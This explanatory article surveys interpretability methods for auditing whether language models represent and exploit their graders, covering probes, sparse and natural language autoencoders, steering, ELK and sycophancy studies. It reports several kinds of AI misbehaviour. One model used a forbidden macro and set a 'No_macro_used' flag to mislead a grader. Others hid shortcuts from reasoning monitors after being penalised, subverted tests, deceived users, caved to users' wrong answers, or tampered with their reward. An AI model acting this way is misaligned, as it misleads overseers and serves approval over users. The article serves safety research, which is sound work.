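# Interpretability audits for models that internally represent their evaluators

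## What an audit looks for inside a model

An alignment audit investigates an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviour. Auditors can prompt a language model and study its replies, or they can examine the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) call tools for the first approach black-box and tools for the second white-box. Their benchmark consists of 56 models with planted behaviours for an auditor to find. Interpretability research supplies the white-box tools.

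Some recent audits look inside a model for a representation of its evaluator, meaning the person or system that judges its outputs. Developers use such judgements to shape language models, so the models probably learn something about their judges. Knowing what people like may simply make a model better at helping them. The worry is that a model could use the same knowledge to win approval for answers that leave the user worse off.

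### The training signal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. This stage, called pretraining, already teaches it a good deal about examiners, reviewers and bosses, because people often write about them. Developers then train the model on how to respond, and from then on a person or a program scores its responses.

Often the scores start with human raters, who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data as part of the data for this later training, along with instructions paired with responses. Raters are slow, so developers usually train a second network, a reward model, to imitate their choices. In the standard method, the reward model gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts the reward model until σ(r(A) − r(B)) is close to the probability that raters prefer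 answer A to answer B, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person reads. In reinforcement learning (RL), the language model writes answers and receives scores, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

For code, mathematics and longer tasks, the score often comes from an automated grader, such as a set of unit tests or another language model.

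Human raters, reward models and unit tests are all stand-ins for what the designers want. A rater with a few minutes can't check every citation in an answer. A reward model copies the raters' habits, including the bad ones, and adds errors of its own. Unit tests cover only the cases their author thought of. If raters prefer confident prose, a model can earn a higher score by being right more often or by sounding surer than it should, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, and the better a model predicts its evaluator, the easier it is for training to find such shortcuts.

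*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives a small example from Anthropic's pre-release audit of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The task instructions forbade macros. The model used one anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true.

### Activations and the tools for working with them

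A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, typically thousands of them. This list is called an activation, and we can treat it as a vector, h. Everything the model goes on to write depends on these vectors, but nobody assigned meanings to the numbers, so a reader can't interpret a raw list. The vectors are easier to study because a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and moving along that direction means having more or less of the concept.

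An audit might check whether a model represents "this answer will be graded on style" when it is about to explain why the sky is blue and its prompt says an examiner will mark the explanation.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations. To detect a style examiner, they would collect a few hundred prompts that include one and a few hundred that don't, record the activation vector h at the same layer for each prompt, and find weights w and an offset b such that σ(w · h + b) is near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second. They would then test the probe on prompts that weren't used to fit it. High accuracy means that the activations contain something that separates the groups. That could be just the presence of the word "style", so a careful test includes prompts that discuss style but don't include an examiner.

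A contrastive-pair vector needs less data. Researchers write two prompts that differ only in one concept, such as "an examiner will grade this on style" and "an examiner will grade this on accuracy", and subtract one activation from the other. Averaging over many such pairs reduces the effect of incidental wording. The resulting vector v works as a probe, since h · v is large when a new activation h points in the same direction. The second prompt strongly affects what v captures. In this example v captures style as opposed to other criteria, but if the second prompt had no examiner, v would mostly capture being graded at all.

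Unlike these two tools, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the auditor to have a concept in mind beforehand. It is a network trained to approximate each activation as a sum of directions from a long fixed list, h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, while keeping nearly all the coefficients a at zero. Each direction d is called a "feature". To learn what a feature stands for, a person or another model reads the texts on which it is most active. For the sky-blue prompt, an auditor would hope to see an active feature whose top texts come from marking schemes and essay competitions. But there may be no such feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that SAEs have unpredictable gaps in coverage and that features can be difficult to label. Or the auditor may find separate active features for exams and prose style, and have to decide whether they together represent the thought in question.

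A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the fixed list with ordinary sentences. Its two halves both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives h and writes a description z, and the activation reconstructor (AR) tries to reproduce h from z alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, ‖h − AR(z)‖², which rewards descriptions that contain the information the reconstructor needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both halves on summaries of text, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. After this step, the reconstructions typically account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after reinforcement learning they account for 60 to 80%. On the sky-blue prompt, the description might include a phrase like "response to be judged on writing quality". Training doesn't directly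 reward accuracy, and the descriptions contain some false details, so auditors read them for recurring themes.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. Researchers take a direction v from a contrastive pair or an SAE feature, and add a multiple of it to h, or subtract one, while the model is writing. If adding the style-grading direction makes the explanation of the sky florid when the prompt mentions no examiner, the direction has some influence on the prose. Researchers need to repeat the test with a random vector of the same size, since a large enough vector in any direction will disturb the output. With NLAs, they can also edit the description, reconstruct an activation from both the old and the new wording, and steer with the difference.

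### Carrying, using and exploiting

An audit can make three separate findings, ranging from "the model represents its grader" to "the model is gaming its grader", and it is easy to mistake the first for the last.

A model *carries* information about the evaluator if researchers can recover that information from its activations. Probes, SAEs and NLAs can all provide evidence of this. The model *uses* the information if its output would have been different had the representation been different. Establishing this requires an intervention such as steering. The model *exploits* the information if it uses it to win approval even when approval and the user's interest diverge. Reading activations isn't enough to establish that last condition, because researchers also have to construct a case where the two diverge and observe which one the model favors.

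In the sky-blue example, a successful probe shows that the model carries the direction. If removing the direction makes the prose plainer, the model was using it, quite possibly to the reader's benefit. The model would be exploiting it if, for example, it dropped a correction the reader needs because the correction spoils the paragraph's flow.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a toy experiment that covers the first two stages and part of the third. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) contained a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but nearly always gave an even one with it, and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the NLA descriptions, along with a suspicion that the whole thing was an alignment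 test. The descriptions also showed the model still considering both odd and even answers.

To find out whether the model used the information it carried, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the edit into a steering vector, and added the vector at a single token of the system prompt. Odd answers became more common, by a wider margin than with a random vector, and the model still always replied with a number. These results are good evidence that the model used the information. The edit replaced only the word for the reward, so the vector is unlikely to have just promoted particular digits.

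Giving the user an even number when they asked for an odd one looks like exploitation, but companies that deploy a model also put legitimate instructions in the system prompt, and a model could read the line of code there as a statement of what the deployer wants. The researchers call the behaviour on this prompt brittle. The macro case is closer to what people fear, since the variable served no purpose the user had asked for and the NLA descriptions presented it as a trick to mislead a grader. However, the evidence in that case is a reading of activations alongside a suspicious output, since the steering experiment used a different model and a different prompt.

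### Why auditors don't stop at the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes much less work than training an autoencoder, and it often works. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how the company used a language model to monitor these texts and caught its models subverting tests in coding tasks and deceiving users. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a reason why models can reveal so much in their reasoning. RL normally scores only the final answer, so training shapes the reasoning, much like the activations, only through its contribution to that answer. A model therefore loses no points for stating an intention in its reasoning that would lose it points in its answer.

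Candid text can still be incomplete. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, describes asking models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The preliminary explanation is that models lean towards "yes" or "no" and then produce arguments to rationalise that answer. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% among production models, but was only 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched on. These low figures cover only one kind of contradiction, in models from early 2025.

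The bigger problem arises when the training signal reaches the reasoning itself. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a similar result from a later Google training run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

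Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and fed into no released model. The 61% refers to the frequency of hacking-related terms, while the features of solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. If that 26% is a fair proxy for the number of hacks, then openly mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth and silent ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who tracked the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, and there the mentions stayed roughly constant, which points to the penalty as the cause. (Even at the end, nearly two thirds of the hacks still came with a mention, so a monitor reading the text would have had plenty to catch.)

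It isn't clear how far this generalises. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well the reasoning exposes misbehaviour, but doesn't exclude effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed a draft and mostly agreed. But Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a case that OpenAI's evidence can't rule out. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected transcripts, and the grader penalised it only there, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while every general measure stayed flat. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the transcripts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so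 this would involve only about 15 in every million. Redwood worries that RL at a leading lab runs on such a scale that even very weak pressure could do damage. The same review puts the share of RL episodes with exposed reasoning at 8% for three Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) also gives evidence that models are bad at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini models do better at this than OpenAI's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does best of all. This might partly explain why the Google accident had such a visible effect, though nobody has tested the connection.

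Some reasoning may also never be written down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step written sequence.

The evaluator problem directly affects other methods that don't look inside the model. Behavioural tests assume that a model acts in a test as it would elsewhere, but OpenAI acknowledges, in a post on situationally aware reasoning, that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such tests. An auditor could ask the model afterwards whether it was thinking about a grader, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question invites the model to work out an answer it had not reached at the time, and that the method depends on an honest reply.

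Activations avoid these difficulties only as long as developers don't train against them. If a developer penalised a model whenever a probe detected a representation of the grader, the Google accident would probably happen again, this time in the activations.

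## Why finding a model of the evaluator does not show what it is used for

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a version of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system picks actions that lead to footage they like. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If so, the predictor presumably contains information about this, since it would need it to predict the footage correctly, and people would want to get that information out of it.

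To make that possible, developers would add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope its answers stay true in cases too complicated for people to follow.

### The truthful reporter and the human simulator

Training could produce a direct translator, which looks up what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it in human terms. It could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. In the training cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss (the error that training reduces). Their answers differ only when the footage misleads. If a thief has taken the diamond and left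 the camera showing a picture of it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, which has a lower loss than the direct translator because it reproduces them.

The human simulator has a model of its evaluator and uses it to the user's detriment. Scores based on human judgement can't reveal this, so Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that depend on how a reporter reaches its answers. One idea is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator needs a model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms and has no concept of a diamond, the dictionary could be more complex than the model of the human.

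Another idea is to penalise a reporter for relying on the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. The counterexample is a thief who will steal only if nobody can notice. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, whether or not he goes on to take it. A reporter that answers from what people will believe can stop computing at that point, while a truthful one has to continue.

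These are worst-case arguments. ARC drops a proposal once someone can describe a plausible situation, however rare, in which it fails. So the report gives a good reason not to infer truthfulness from good answers in training, but it does not estimate which reporter ordinary training would produce.

### Looking for truth and finding Alice

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human judgements altogether. They write out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻), and record the model's activations on both. They subtract the average activation of each group, so that the final word itself doesn't give the answer away. Then they fit a probe p, which turns an activation into a probability that the statement is true, by minimising

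[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term rules out the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to everything. The fitting uses no labels. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe with access to labels. When the prompt contained a string of wrong answers, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's stayed above 82%. The probe seemed to have found information about the correct answers inside the model, even when the model's output was wrong.

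Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this formula has no special connection to truth. If h is any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can output h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻. The left-hand term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is 0, and the other term is 0 because one of the two outputs is always 0. Which property the probe picks up depends on what stands out in the activations, which the researchers found they could control.

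They first added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. Then they included in the prompt what a character called Alice thought of each film, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't state her view of the final example. Almost half of the probes still predicted her answer, though other label-free methods mostly predicted the correct one.

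If the character in the prompt were a grader, an auditor looking for what the model knows could instead find what the grader thinks, and one looking for the grader's beliefs could find someone else's. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps them predict internet text. They also admit that their probe may not track the beliefs of Alice, the character in their prompts. It might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. The same doubt applies to a probe for a grader's preference.

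### Decodable and unused

Even when a probe correctly identifies a property that a model represents, the model may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the direction it relied on, and fitted another probe to what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label, then checked whether BERT could still predict words.

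One probe detected with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. BERT's word prediction accuracy stayed at 94% after the researchers deleted that information. For broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the probe reached 92%, and deleting the information cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion, although six is a small sample. The researchers suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case it no longer needed the information by the layer where they deleted it.

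Later work finds similar gaps in other networks. In the small transformers of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes recover three facts about a string of brackets, but performance depends on only one of them, the bracket that has to close next. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B, a much larger model, probes can often recover which broader concept a term falls under, but the matching directions only weakly control the model's predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also finds the reverse in vision models that count objects. Swapping certain activations in the middle layers changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. An auditor whose probe fails therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent its evaluator.

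### Earning reward without representing it

A model can also score well with no representation of its grader. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and bin it. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a real game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for.

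The original argument assumed that a system wouldn't know about reward early in training. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner (2025) concedes that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may well have thoughts about it that training could strengthen. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that pursues the reward signal for its own sake, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

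Others disagree. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* relays the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do produce systems that optimise for reward. One reply to Turner's later post takes a middle position, arguing that models such as OpenAI's o3 try to "solve the task", but that what they count as the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people meant.

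The tampering result doesn't settle much about evaluators, because a model can work for a grader's approval without touching the code that computes the reward. Turner's argument that a model can flatter users purely out of habit is more useful to auditors. Such a model could do harm without containing any representation of a grader. Turner also points out that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that nobody has a reliable way to test which motive produced it.

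### Three models and one probe

Suppose a company has three writing assistants. Every prompt includes a note about grading that implies the grader prefers either long or short answers. In all three models, a probe recovers this preference with 99% accuracy. Model A ignores the preference and bases the length of its answers on the question. Model B treats the preference as evidence of what the user wants. Model C writes answers of the preferred length in order to satisfy the grader.

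| Prompt | A ignores the grader | B infers the user's wish | C aims at the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader prefers long, user doesn't mention length | Length suits the question | Long | Long |
| Same prompt, representation removed | Length suits the question | Length suits the question | Length suits the question |
| Grader prefers long, user asks for short | Short | Short | Long |
| Same prompt, representation removed | Short | Short | Short |

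The probe result is equally likely under all three descriptions, so an auditor who considered them equally plausible beforehand should still do so afterwards. Removing the representation distinguishes A from B and C, provided the user hasn't mentioned length. If the user has asked for a short answer, B writes one with or without the representation, just as A does. A prompt in which the user's explicit request conflicts with the grader's preference then distinguishes B from C, because only C disobeys the request. Removing the representation on that prompt is more informative still, because only C's answer changes, and the change links its disobedience to that particular representation.

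When the user hasn't mentioned length, B and C write the same answers. If graders like padding and readers don't, both models pad and serve readers equally badly. In practice, they differ in that B stops padding when someone asks it to.

The conflict test works only if the user's request is explicit. Suppose B starts with even odds on whether the user prefers long or short answers, and has learned that graders share the user's preference nine times out of ten. If the grader prefers long answers, the odds are 9 to 1 that the user does too. If a direct request for a short answer is 99 to 1 evidence the other way, and independent of the grader's preference, the combined odds are 99 to 9, or 11 to 1, in favour of short, and B writes a short answer. But if the user only hints at being in a hurry, and the hint is 4 to 1 evidence for short, the odds are still 9 to 4 in favour of long. B then writes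 a long answer because it infers that the user wants one, and the auditor mistakes B for C.

### What the removal test can miss

Researchers can't delete a concept from a network as cleanly as the example assumes. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measures how thoroughly an intervention changes its target (completeness) and how little it disturbs everything else (selectivity). In BERT, on a task about matching verbs to their subjects, every method tested traded some completeness for selectivity or the reverse, and none was reliable at all layers. If the deletion is incomplete, C may behave as before and be mistaken for A. If it damages other information, A's answers may change, and A may be mistaken for B or C.

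Deletion methods did much worse than methods that replace one value with another. In the example, an auditor would do better to change "prefers long" to "prefers short" and check whether the answers get shorter. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a newer editing method that achieves perfect completeness in tests that include Llama 3 8B. The method is also more reliable overall than older ones on all but one set of tests. Those tests cover grammar, and a grader's preference is probably harder to isolate than whether a noun is plural.

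The network may also compensate for the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model was disabled, a later layer often took over part of its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of repair in several model families after disabling attention heads, which are smaller components. The repair was usually partial and varied a lot between prompts, so removing a representation that the model uses heavily should normally have some detectable effect, but removing one it uses lightly might not.

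A more basic problem is that the probe may point at the wrong part of the activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took an existing truth probe for Gemma 2 9B, whose prompt told it to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features both by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True or False answer is to them. Only 12 features were in the top hundred of both rankings.

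Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. An auditor who deleted the features the probe weighted most heavily would have seen few answers change, and might have concluded that the model made little use of the information. Ranking the features on one half of the statements and testing on the other half narrows the gap to 12.2% against 8.5%, but removing the shared features still flips more answers.

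Even when altering a model's internal state has a large effect on its answers, that effect needs interpretation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers respond to changes in the predictor's internal state, on the grounds that a truthful reporter has to use that state. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find believable. Altering the state would change the simulator's answers, even though it ignores what the state means. Tiwari and colleagues found a more ordinary case. Removing the shared features mostly pushed answers from True to False, whichever was correct, and made the model no more accurate, so the features had a causal role but didn't simply represent what the model believes.

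### What the conflict test can miss

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Read literally, this definition covers both model B and model C, so their measurement uses cases where the grader and another party want different things. Without such a conflict, a model told only what the grader wants may infer that users want the same thing. They call this inference belief transfer and observed it in preliminary experiments.

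A capable version of model C could still pass. It might recognise an obvious clash between user and grader as a test, guess that whoever set the test rewards loyalty to users, and side with the user for that reason. Højmark and colleagues show hand-picked transcripts of models reasoning this way. Siding with the user is therefore weaker evidence than siding with the grader, at least when the prompt sets up the clash.

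The test also doesn't show why a model sides with the grader. The model might treat approval as an end in itself, or seek approval so that developers don't modify it and it can pursue some other goal later. Both motives produce the same behavior while a grader is present, but they could lead to very different behavior once it is gone. The result is also specific to the setting tested. A model might follow users in conversation and graders in coding tasks that resemble its training, so its choice in a conflict about the length of an essay is weak evidence of what it would do with a failing unit test.

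### Whether an unused model of the evaluator matters

If a model is like A, there is a good case for not intervening. Pretraining probably gives every capable model some knowledge of what evaluators like, so a probe for that knowledge would succeed on all of them and couldn't identify the dangerous ones. Trying to train the knowledge away would also do harm, because assistants need it to make sensible guesses when people don't spell out what they want.

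The case for worrying is that a model needs this knowledge to exploit its evaluator, so one that already has it is closer to doing so. Turner's concession about pretraining supports this, since training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if they occur. Højmark and colleagues expect models that better understand their own situation to discover reward-seeking more readily, even with no increase in reinforcement learning. A finding that a model does not use this knowledge also covers only the prompts tested.

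When examining one model at a single moment, the harmless interpretation seems the better default, because the representation alone is no evidence of a bad motive. It makes more sense to watch for change. If removing the representation has no effect on an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) but a large effect on a later one, the model has probably begun to use it. The next step would be to run a conflict test on the later checkpoint to find out whether the model is turning into B or C.

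## Probes for what users, raters and reward models want

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, so the labels matter at least as much as the accuracy. Researchers have fitted probes to several things that sound like a model of the evaluator, and many of these probes are more than 90% accurate. But few of the researchers were trying to catch a model gaming its grader, and their labels range from a user's age to whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. An auditor who borrows such a probe needs to know what it detects and whether anyone has tested it on cases where the rater and the user want different things.

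### Models of the user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a representation of the user inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They used this model and GPT-3.5 to generate 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user of a given age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. After the user's last message they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) and fitted a logistic probe to the activation at the final token. On held-out conversations, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age.

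To test whether the model uses this impression, the researchers wrote 30 questions per trait whose answers might depend on that trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards opposite values of the trait and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its value. GPT-4 was right on 80 to 93% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also fitted a second set of probes at the end of the user's message instead of the added words. These were two or three percentage points worse at reading the traits but better at steering, with success rates of 93 to 100%. The less accurate probes therefore better matched what the model uses when it answers.

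One effect of the steering was bad for the user. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. There is no evidence that the model gave this answer because it predicted approval. It may instead have learned to associate poorer travellers with connecting flights.

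A model of a rater would also have to include the rater's beliefs, since raters reward what looks right to them. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories to test whether language models represent other people's beliefs. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but misses it in the other, so she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

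The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a story about a character named Noor, followed by a statement about the milk in the story. For each attention head, they fitted one logistic probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most heads' probes did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but those for a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

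Without steering, Mistral answered only 33% of the false-belief questions correctly. Steering along a direction for "she believes it and it is false" raised this to 66%, while steering along a random direction had no effect. Accuracy on the true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%, but the share of stories where Mistral got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. The results were less convincing for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%, so the steering seems to have pushed its answers towards one option without making it better at tracking beliefs.

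Neither study includes a rater, but the story design would be easy to adapt. Noor's belief differs from the truth in half of the stories, so a probe that only tracked the truth would fail on that half. An auditor could replace Noor with a grader and write prompts so that the grader's taste matches the user's request in only half of them.

### When the user's opinion bends the answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. It is closer to the evaluator problem because researchers often attribute it to training on human preferences.

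In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer under mild pressure. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and then replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%. Logistic probes on Gemma's residual stream, the main activation vector that each layer passes to the next, were up to 99.6% accurate at distinguishing dialogues in which Gemma gave in from those in which it kept its answer.

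Steering with this very accurate probe barely helped, and Gemma still gave up 41.2% of its correct answers. Steering a small set of attention heads worked better and cut the rate to 34.4% for Gemma and 25.0% for Llama. Steering the heads in random directions gave rates of 45.1% and 42.7%, so about a third of Llama's improvement could come from any disturbance to the heads. The heads with the most accurate probes mostly attend to the user's doubt and to the model's apology.

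The probe's 99.6% accuracy may come from recognising the wording of an apology, since models that give in tend to begin with phrases like "You are absolutely correct to question me!" Its accuracy was already high in the early layers, which fits this explanation. But the direction in the attention heads seems to capture more than wording, because in some of the steered dialogues Gemma still apologised profusely and then repeated its correct answer.

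### What the text alone gives away

A text-only baseline checks for this problem. Researchers train a second classifier on the same labels but give it only the text, not the activations. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the auditor could have read the text instead, and the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything hidden.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) applied this check to four small reasoning models. In each conversation, the user describes a personal connection to a topic, then asks a science question and suggests a wrong answer. The model usually answers these questions correctly without pressure. Duszenko looked for the sentences in the written reasoning that commit the model to the user's answer. To test a sentence, he had the model complete the reasoning 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it. The sentence counts as a "sycophantic anchor"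 if including it lowers the share of correct final answers by more than a set threshold. One model was reasoning correctly about earthquakes until it mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed the user's village, and at that sentence it switched to the user's suggestion of tidal waves.

Logistic probes at the ends of sentences were 74 to 85% accurate at distinguishing sycophantic anchors from sentences that commit a model to the correct answer. The probes were compared, using a threshold of 20 percentage points, with a text-only classifier based on word counts that gave distinctive words more weight.

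| Model | Probe on activations | Classifier on words | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

The Llama model's activations contain information that word counts miss. Word counts are a fairly weak baseline, however, and a language model given the same sentences might close some of the gap. On Falcon, an auditor would have done better using word counts than activations. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, a hybrid of two architectures, stores the relevant information in components that the probe doesn't reach. This is possible but untested, and the evidence for it is confusing because the paper reports probe accuracy at Falcon's layer 34 as chance in one place and 79.3% in another.

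Duszenko also fitted probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. These reached 55 to 68%, compared with 73 to 78% at the anchor, and Duszenko concludes that the models drift into agreement as they reason. This seems right for the Llama model, at 55%, but in the smallest Qwen model, at 68%, some of the inclination to agree was probably present before the reasoning began.

### Whether the model notices the error

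Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect that a claim is false even when they agree with it, and that sycophancy and lying share a circuit, a small set of attention heads that performs the same function in both. Pandey ranked heads by how much their output changes between prompts in which a user states a wrong answer and prompts in which the user states a correct one. A second ranking compared true and false statements with no user involved. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings. Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the share of top heads in both rankings ranged from 40% to 87%, where chance would produce an overlap of about one head.

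Both measurements compare false claims with true ones, so the overlap mostly shows that the same heads respond to falsehood, whoever asserts it. When Pandey used a comparison that didn't involve correctness, the overlap in Gemma fell to 5 of 15. "Lying" is a strong word here, because Pandey defines it as an internal signal that separates true from false assertions and makes no claim about intent.

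The causal test is more informative. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B made it agree with wrong users 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model resist agreeing with users who are wrong. At 70 billion parameters, silencing them no longer had a reliable effect, probably because other components compensate. But removing the sycophancy direction from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B raised its agreement rate by 27 points.

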